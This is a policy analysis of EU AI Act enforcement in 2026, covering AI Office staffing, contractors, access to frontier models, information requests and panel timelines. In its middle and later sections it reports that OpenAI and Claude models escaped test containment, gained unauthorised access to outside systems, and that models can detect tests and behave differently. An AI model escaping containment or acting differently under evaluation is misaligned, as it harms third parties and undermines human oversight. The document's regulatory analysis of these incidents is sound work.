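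A Commission official gave a detailed count just before enforcement began. As Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported on 30 July, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Together these two teams make up about half of the Office:

38 + 34 = 72

The other teams do work such as supporting AI research and encouraging companies to use AI.

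Other figures from 2026 differ slightly from these. Two days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 for the evaluation unit, which is probably the AI safety team at a slightly different date. Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Either a few people had left by July or she included some whom the later counts left out. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which fits either team alone but not both together.

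The Office therefore has between 35 and 40 people for AI safety, or about four for each of the roughly ten companies that Virkkunen says have the most advanced models.

The number 38 also appears in a different context, because the Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for enforcement. The Associated Press (AP) reported on 31 July that the Office was already expanding by this number. According to Soares, though, the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so they should not yet be added to the total. If the EU funds them all, the Office will have:

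145 + 38 = 183

Only some of the new staff would test models, since the Omnibus also made the Office responsible for many chatbots and other AI systems.

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, considers the Office significantly under-resourced. He reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise GPAI models. Even if all 38 new employees joined the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people, 50 short of the recommendation. He notes that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act could draw on a larger staff and on years of experience in competition cases.

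### Recruitment and pay

The Office now has more staff than originally planned. In February 2024 the Commission intended to employ about 100 people, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*, a Romanian news report. Twenty were to move from elsewhere in the Commission's digital department, and the other 80 were to be national experts and contract staff. National experts are on loan from their governments, and contract staff usually have fixed terms. Hiring specialists this way is quicker than holding the EU's competitions for permanent officials, but the Office may lose people just as they get to know a company's models.

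Pay is a harder problem. The estimated basic salary for the Lead Scientific Adviser was at most €15,000 a month:

12 × €15,000 = €180,000 a year

This is a good salary for a public servant, but a leading AI company can offer an experienced researcher far more, often including shares. The Office's less senior testers presumably earn less than its top scientist. The Office cannot match those offers, so it has to attract people who want to work in the public interest.

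According to Virkkunen's reply to parliament, most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That suits the current risks as she described them to the German news agency dpa in October. She said they were mainly in cybersecurity, but warned that terrorists might one day use AI to develop biological weapons (dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). A cybersecurity specialist cannot judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and the Office has hired outside organisations to do that.

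### Computers and contractors

Computing power is probably less of a constraint than skilled staff. Under the European Commission's 2026 rules on evaluations, the Office can demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, so it does not need its own supercomputer to run tests. Running a test can also be cheap. An attempt on the UK institute's cyber range typically cost a few hundred dollars, and the months of preparation were a far greater burden.

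The Office still needs its own secure computers for some work, such as retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. In September the Commission was building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what companies told it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In July it had also announced a platform with simulated environments that hospitals, banks and energy companies could learn from too (AWP's *Nach US-Blockade*). Officials could use a simulated hospital network to test how well a model attacks such a network without endangering patients.

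The Office buys much of its evaluation work from contractors. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender divided into six contracts. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and socio-technical risks. The contract for cyber offence was worth €2 million, and those for CBRN harm and loss of control €1.8 million each, according to *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

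FAR.AI, the non-profit co-founded by the Scientific Panel member Adam Gleave, won the CBRN contract. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it described three years of work with SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats. They will hold workshops with the Office to work out how an attacker might use a model and what level of capability would be dangerous. They will then develop tests, try to get dangerous help from the models, and brief the Commission on new developments. If the contract is worth the full amount in the tender, the budget is:

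€1.8 million ÷ 3 = €600,000 a year

Three partners and three subcontractors share this money, so it will pay for only a few full-time specialists.

Work on cyber offence went to a consortium of the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and the French national testing laboratory, LNE. Capgemini will develop tests and carry out technical assessments when the Office asks for them, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The announcement came in November, three months after enforcement began, although cybersecurity was the risk that worried Virkkunen most. ITPro suggests that the programme could lead to compulsory audits before models are released. That would require legislators to change the AI Act, because a contract with a consultancy cannot impose new duties on AI companies.

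Contractors let the Office use skills it could not hire, but they also bring possible conflicts of interest. Large consultancies often build their customers' software on AI companies' models, so they may have business ties to the companies whose models they test. FAR.AI, which panel member Gleave co-founded, now earns money from the office the panel advises. This could make him more reluctant to criticise the Office, though it gives him no reason to favour an AI company. The Commission could exclude him from panel tasks that involve the Office's CBRN tests.

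### From offers to access

In early April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave it to only about 40 organisations, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), a Slovak news report. Of these, only the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model, was outside the United States.

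In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission and the member states about the company's plan to share defensive tools (iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*). By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos. The Decoder reported that the Commission's spokesman would not tell a journalist whether the Commission had asked for access. The Commission had also not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department would receive OpenAI's model.

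The same month, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked Virkkunen to get ENISA access to this kind of model, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. At the end of May, after a meeting in San Francisco, Anthropic offered ENISA access. The two sides still had to agree on the terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

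In mid-June the American government ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. It lifted the order more than two weeks later. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic had introduced the first version. By contrast, it had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's launch on 3 September.

Anthropic gave the EU access to Mythos soon after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but there is little evidence that the powers caused this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Clubic calls the tests an early use of Article 55, but that article sets out companies' duties, and the power to demand access comes from Article 92. The prospect of a formal demand may still have made Anthropic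 more willing to agree.

ENISA's access was also limited and did not include Mythos 5.1, the newest version at the time. ENISA's expertise is in cybersecurity, so its tests will not show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. ENISA also does not enforce the AI Act. The AI Office would benefit from ENISA's findings, but how far it could use them against Anthropic may depend on what ENISA agreed to.

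Even with its new powers, the Commission might have trouble demanding access to a model like Mythos. The AI Act covers models on the EU market, and a company that has supplied a model only to selected American partners could argue that the model is not on that market. A provider could also face an American order to deny foreigners access and a European decision requiring it to give them access. The Commission could then keep the model off the EU market, but European companies and hospitals would lose a tool for finding their own weaknesses, and criminals elsewhere might still get hold of it.

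According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. The teams could follow a model's development before anyone outside the company used it. But sending two people to each of ten companies would take 20 people, more than half of the Office's safety team. Those employees might also grow close to the engineers they worked with every day.

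### Results that are hard to interpret

Martino Lena argues that access is necessary but not enough, because a company's safety claims also depend on its judgements. The company decides what "safe" means, which evidence is conclusive and when to stop testing. Suppose two companies test whether their models help with making a pathogen. One stops after a week of failed attempts, while the other hires virologists to keep trying for three months. Both can truthfully report that they found no dangerous help, but the second company's result is much more reassuring.

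She proposes a public taxonomy, or standard list, of such choices. Companies could still choose for themselves but would have to disclose what they chose. This would suit an understaffed regulator, because officials could quickly see which company had stopped testing early and start with that one. It would work less well if companies learned to describe weak tests in the approved terms, so the Office would still have to repeat some of the tests.

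Models that detect a test may behave differently during it than in ordinary use, which makes any regulator's evaluation harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute's findings of December 2026 illustrate this.

### The requests for information of August 2026

The Office began by asking for documents. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. Mondaq's legal commentary gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

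There were two sets of requests. Mondaq describes the recipients and the subjects, and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* gives more detail on the safety questions:

| | Safety and security | Transparency and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Developers of some of the most advanced models | Companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the Office's informal dialogues |
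| Subjects | Preventing theft of the model by people or other AI systems; outside evaluators' access and what the company did about their advice; monitoring of use after release | How the company follows EU copyright rules; a detailed summary of the training data |

Borak gives a total of more than 30 companies for all the requests, with recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq counts more than 30 in the copyright group alone, so the total could be somewhat higher than the usual figure. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

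The safety questions suit a small office. A company's policy may promise that outside evaluators can test its models freely, but it is much harder to exaggerate in a list of what they asked for, what they received and which of their recommendations the company followed. Officials can also compare the answers with what the evaluators remember.

The letters carried the misleading title "Simple request for information". A company may decline a simple request about an AI system, but these requests concerned models, so a provider that ignored one would risk a fine. (Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover for this, but the usual 3% limit for model providers applies.)

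Little is known about the answers. In October the Commission was still reviewing them and had not announced any breach or penalty, according to the news site Arab48. The Commission did not name the companies. Virkkunen told dpa that month that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. But OpenAI and Anthropic also received separate questions about security incidents in October, so it is unclear from her statement which companies were on the August list.

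The Office can also learn from people who work with AI providers. When enforcement began, it opened a tool for them to report possible violations securely, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer might report that managers had ended a test early. That could save the Office weeks of searching through documents, although officials would still have to check the report.

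### Early enforcement or constructive dialogue

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups, including SaferAI, wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties where appropriate. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its scarce staff on the few providers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. She said it could address cyber risks first, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because they had not yet produced a visible "warning shot".

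SaferAI has a financial interest in closer supervision of the most capable models, because the Office pays it for CBRN work and such supervision could bring it more contracts. But criticising a client in public takes some courage, and the argument does not depend on who makes it. A serious test takes months, so the Office cannot run one for every provider.

The Commission prefers to start by talking to providers. An official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with them, and the Commission has written that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because its technical dialogues continue. This makes practical sense, since engineers talking to each other can quickly resolve questions that lawyers might argue about for months. The Commission also has a political motive for caution. After it announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under another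 law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price".

Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent for early enforcement without early fines. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect for large platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that companies began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

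The Office's August requests followed some of the advice from both sides. The Office acted within about three weeks of gaining its powers and put its safety questions to developers of the most advanced models, as Touzet wanted. It also wrote to more than 30 companies. Although its staff is small, the compliance team could handle the copyright questions while the safety team worked on the models. The companies in the copyright group had stayed out of the informal dialogues, so the requests also showed others that they could not avoid the Office's questions by refusing to talk.

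Dialogue works less well when a company has something to lose by sharing, as in the months of talks over Mythos. In October the Commission also decided that the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their security incidents was insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews. It then sent them formal questions. In early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*), so it had apparently not yet used Article 92 to demand access to their models.

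The Office should probably keep negotiating with companies but set a deadline. It could give a company two weeks to agree on access to a new model, then adopt a formal decision if there is no agreement. It could reserve its own long tests for the few most capable models and send document requests to everyone else. It would have to revise the list of companies often, because the makers of open-weight models are only a few months behind.

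## Can these bodies keep pace with technical change?

In August 2026 the AI Office asked developers how they contain their models, 34 days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. The Scientific Panel met to discuss such incidents 80 days after the disclosure, and by early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Over the same year Anthropic released a new version of its most powerful model every two to three months. How well the EU keeps up depends on whether one measures how long it takes to set up a body, how long that body takes to respond to an event, or how fast the models change.

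### Setting up the panel and the sandboxes

The Scientific Panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, almost 28 months after the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The panel's rules and two European Commission publications, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), give the dates in between.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
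|---|---|---|
| Writing the panel's rules | 1 August 2024 to 7 March 2025 | 218 |
| Preparing the call for experts | 7 March to 16 June 2025 | 101 |
| Call open | 16 June to 14 September 2025 | 90 |
| Choosing the members | 14 September 2025 to 1 June 2026 | 260 |
| Appointment to first meeting in person | 1 June to 23 November 2026 | 175 |
| Total | | 844 |

According to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, the Commission planned to launch the call "shortly" when it adopted the rules. The launch took more than three months. Choosing the members took longer than any other stage, and the Commission appointed them 303 days after the Act's provisions on the panel began to apply.

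The United Nations appointed its AI panel faster than the EU did. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members 170 days later, on 12 February 2026, although it had more than twice as many candidates as the EU. The EU's call and selection took 350 days. Some of the extra time went to useful work, since the Commission had to fill national quotas and collect declarations of interest for publication, but it seems unlikely that this work needed another six months.

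Bodies made up of officials can start much sooner. The AI Board held its first official meeting 40 days after the Act entered into force, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024). Governments only had to send people they already employed.

The late appointment probably did less damage than one might expect from a wait of 844 days. The panel was in place two months before the Commission could enforce the rules on foundation models, so no enforcement decision had to wait for it. But it was appointed too late to contribute to the Code of Practice or the Commission's guidelines, both published in July 2025. The EU will not have to create the panel again, but it will need to appoint new members when the present terms end. If the next call and selection also take 350 days, the Commission will need to open the call by mid-June 2027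 to have them in place on time.

The sandboxes are further behind. The Commission adopted the common rules for them on 10 November 2026, 100 days after the original deadline for every country to have one. The Omnibus postponed that deadline, leaving governments 265 days after the rules were adopted to open their sandboxes. Without it, they would have had to open them before they knew the rules. Spain had already begun its trial in April 2025.

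### The July incidents and the EU's response

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that several OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model used only internally.

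Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe's response to the OpenAI incident had been "silence". Europe was largely silent in public, but a Commission official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that both companies had informed the Commission before they went public. At that point the Commission could request more information but could not require the companies to provide it.

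| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's disclosure | 0 |
| 30 July | Anthropic's disclosure | 9 |
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers | 12 |
| 24 August | First requests for information to developers | 34 |
| 21 September | The UN's panel publishes its assessment | 62 |
| 9 October | Special meeting of the EU's panel | 80 |
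| 14 October | Press report of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | 85 |
| 24 November | Both companies' replies arrive | 126 |
| 6 December | The Commission is still assessing the replies | 138 |

The August requests already covered part of the problem. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the panel in October that the first requests included questions about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

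Asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves took longer. The panel's special meeting on 9 October dealt with loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves and "monitorability", which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. Members then contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission, the two companies had to describe all instances in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed as a result. Asking for all instances was sensible, because a narrower question would have let a company describe only the cases it had already made public.

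The panel may have done this very quickly. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared five days after the meeting, and by then the Office had already sent requests to both companies. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, a French news report, reports two requests to each company, so the panel's questions may have gone into a second round instead. If the reply date KultureGeek gives is right, the answers arrived the day after the panel met in Brussels, too late for members to discuss them there.

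Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request for information is a preliminary step before formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open them that month or in January. Two days later, the Commission still said publicly that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

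### Would an alert have been faster?

A qualified alert could have produced a decision much sooner. Suppose a panel member had drafted one on the day of OpenAI's disclosure and a majority had approved it within a week. The AI Office would then have had two weeks to decide whether to act:

21 July + 7 days + 14 days = 11 August

That is 59 days before the special meeting. The legal minimum is even shorter, because the European Commission's rules set no waiting period, so the Office could decide on the day an alert arrives. However, the example is optimistic because it requires 31 people to agree within a week, less than two months after their appointment, and assumes the Office asks no further questions.

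An alert would also have given the Office no new information, because the companies had already come forward themselves. The procedure is meant for dangers that officials have missed or would rather ignore. Most of the delay came after the companies came forward, while the Commission decided what to ask and waited for answers. An alert would have helped mainly by giving the Office a deadline for its decision.

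The companies' own delays matter too. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and that the company began its review on 23 July, after learning of OpenAI's disclosure. The review therefore began at least 84 days after that incident. Anthropic had found all three cases by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. No regulator or panel could have responded to an incident that the developer had not noticed.

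To remedy this, about 400 scientists have signed a letter calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually become public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a news story based on Reuters. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, who sits on both the EU's and the UN's panels. With such a registry, Anthropic might have heard of similar incidents elsewhere and checked its records earlier. The AI Act already obliges providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Office, but those reports do not automatically reach other developers.

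The UN's panel informed the public sooner than the EU's did. In its September assessment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that three conditions for losing control had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. By December, the EU's panel had made public only the subjects of its questions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the EU's panel was helping officials prepare those questions for a possible legal case.

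### A new model every two or three months

Anthropic introduced Mythos in early April 2026. Mythos 5 was in use by mid-June, Mythos 5.1 followed in September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. In the 138 days between OpenAI's disclosure and the Commission's statement of 6 December, each company released at least two new versions of its leading model.

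Version numbers reveal little about how much a model has improved, so a benchmark is a better guide. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients once paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2:

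41.3 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 16.5

This entire rise took place between the Scientific Panel's application deadline and its first in-person meeting. An expert who applied in the summer of 2025 with a thorough knowledge of AI agents would have had to relearn much of the subject before the meeting. This is a good reason for members to keep their research jobs, and for the Commission to replace those who stop following the field.

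The index measures paid work, not danger, and the other leading models in Anthropic's comparison scored only about 21%. Still, an agent that can finish a long freelance project can probably carry out a long series of harmful steps, so regulators should expect the two abilities to improve together to some extent.

Developers release new versions of a model faster than evaluators can build good tests. The UK institute worked on its cyber range for five months, about as long as Anthropic took to get from the first Mythos to Mythos 5.1. The range remained useful through several models, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every attempt, so the range can no longer measure how much better Astra's successor would be. An office that waits for a worrying model before starting work on a test will usually be too late.

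### Duties that do not depend on the technology

Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The best argument for this view is that the Act defines many duties by their outcome. A provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever kind of model it builds. If legislators had required a particular filter in 2024, developers might still be installing it long after attackers had learned to get around it.

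The July incidents support the argument. A year earlier, the Code of Practice had listed loss of control among the four risks that signatories must address. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, so the Office could ask them about their containment without waiting for a new law.

Broad duties save legislators time, but officials and judges will have to spend some of that time later working out the details. Article 55, for example, does not specify how securely a developer must isolate a model during a test. The Commission will have to argue that a particular set-up was inadequate, and the company can reply that it followed normal industry practice. Several cases may have to go through the courts before developers know what the duty requires.

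The panel can also start work without being asked, which is another point in the EU's favour, although members have made little visible use of this freedom. In November they were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Office invited them to suggest further topics "for discussion with the AI Office". By contrast, the panel contributed its questions for OpenAI and Anthropic within a few weeks at most. Part-time experts seem to answer a precise question faster than they set their own agenda, which is unsurprising, since the Commission pays them only for work the Office has requested.

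The Office's whistleblower tool could also help officials learn of problems sooner. It lets employees remain anonymous, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. The tool would not have helped with Anthropic's April incident if nobody at the company knew about it.

The same article quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects the authorities to issue more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. Orders suit a fast-moving technology better than fines, because an order to improve test environments would also protect against the next model.

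### Is the compute threshold ageing?

The threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk stays the same while developers learn to train better models with less computing power.

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues measured this trend in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They compared more than 200 results from language models between 2012 and 2023 and estimated how much compute each year's methods needed to predict text equally well. The amount halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the trend has continued, then in the 28 months between the Act's entry into force and December 2026 the requirement has halved three and a half times:

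28 ÷ 8 = 3.5

10^25 ÷ 2^3.5 ≈ 9 × 10^23

A developer could then match a model at the 2024 threshold with less than a tenth of the compute. Across the plausible range, the compute needed is between about 2 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations. This extrapolation is rough because the data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, not how well they find weaknesses in software. But even at the slowest rate in the range, a model with a quarter of the compute would match one that legislators considered worth watching in 2024.

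The opposite problem is that more models cross the threshold as computing power gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The AI Office's safety team has fewer than 40 people. If most of these models are unremarkable by then, officials could spend much of their time on notifications from companies that pose little danger.

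Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defended compute as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, but not as a measure of danger. The Act mostly follows Heim and Koessler's view, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and a provider can argue that a model above it is harmless.

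Even as a filter, the threshold has to be roughly right. The Commission can change it, add benchmarks and update the criteria for designation through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given by the legislators. Parliament and the Council then normally have three months to object and can extend this by another three. This is far quicker than amending the Act through the Omnibus, and the panel's tasks already include advising on how to classify models. Yet the threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026, although the legislators had changed many other parts of the Act over the previous year.

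One alternative is a threshold that moves with the industry. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year, which the AI Office could realistically examine. But a model would drop out of the class once competitors trained much larger ones, even if it could still help someone make a pathogen. The Commission would do better to keep a fixed threshold for notification and use capability tests to decide which models deserve close attention. The panel could help design those tests, but it has only begun to discuss its work on evaluations.

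### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's rules mostly concern models that a company places on the market, but a company can now use a powerful model for months before selling it, or never sell it. OpenAI describes the model behind most of the OpenAI incident as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but used it only for research. A higher or lower threshold would therefore not have settled that model's legal position.

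Because the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes research models before release, a company could argue that it need not notify the Commission of a model it has no plans to sell. One recital adopted by the Council of the European Union supports this argument by exempting models used purely for internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

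A European Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the AI Act during testing. But the Act would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. Lawyers have disputed this because the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents both happened during tests, which the Act exempts. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not include an accidental escape.

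The official's interpretation would also be poorly suited to preventing escapes, because a developer would have no duty to contain its model until containment had already failed. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. Bloomberg's sources described the possible case in similar terms, as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

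The argument is probably easier to make against Anthropic. Its three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. If Opus 4.7 was on sale in the EU when the company tested it, Anthropic already had duties for that model and could not argue that it was a research project. OpenAI's internal model is a harder case, and a court may have to decide it.

There are good reasons to exempt research. Developers need to test whether a model can hack into a network, and a law that made every such test a legal risk would discourage testing and hurt universities too. But the exemption rests on the assumption that a model can do little harm before its release, which the July incidents disproved. The scientists who called for an international body want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Legislators could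 make a smaller change to the Act by requiring developers to notify the Office when they start to use a model above the threshold internally, whether or not they plan to sell it.

The EU's advisory tools cannot fill this gap. A company will not normally apply to a regulatory sandbox with a model it does not intend to sell, and panel members can hardly raise an alert about a model they do not know exists.

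### Law, politics and capacity

The law caused few of the long delays in 2026. Legislators had let the Commission enforce the rules on foundation models only from 2 August, so it had no powers for the first 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Two weeks for an alert is reasonable. The research exemption could cause a much longer delay, because a dispute over it might last for years in court.

Politics played a larger part in setting up the two tools. The member states had to approve the panel's rules, and the quotas they wanted complicated the selection. The extra year for sandboxes was also a political decision, although a shortage of capacity prompted it. Pressure from Washington could slow the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is no evidence so far that it has.

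From August, the Commission itself caused most of the delay. It could have sent both companies formal questions about the incidents on the first day of enforcement, but until October it relied on documents they had volunteered. A small staff and the August holidays may explain some of this, but the preference for dialogue probably mattered as much. Dialogue is reasonable when the subject is a copyright policy, but after a model has broken into another company's systems, the Office should send a formal request at once and continue the conversation while it waits for the reply.

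The Commission could also promise to convene the panel within two weeks of learning about a serious incident. If those two weeks had run from the start of enforcement, the panel would have met by 16 August, 54 days earlier than it did. Members could have met online, and neither change would require amending the Act.
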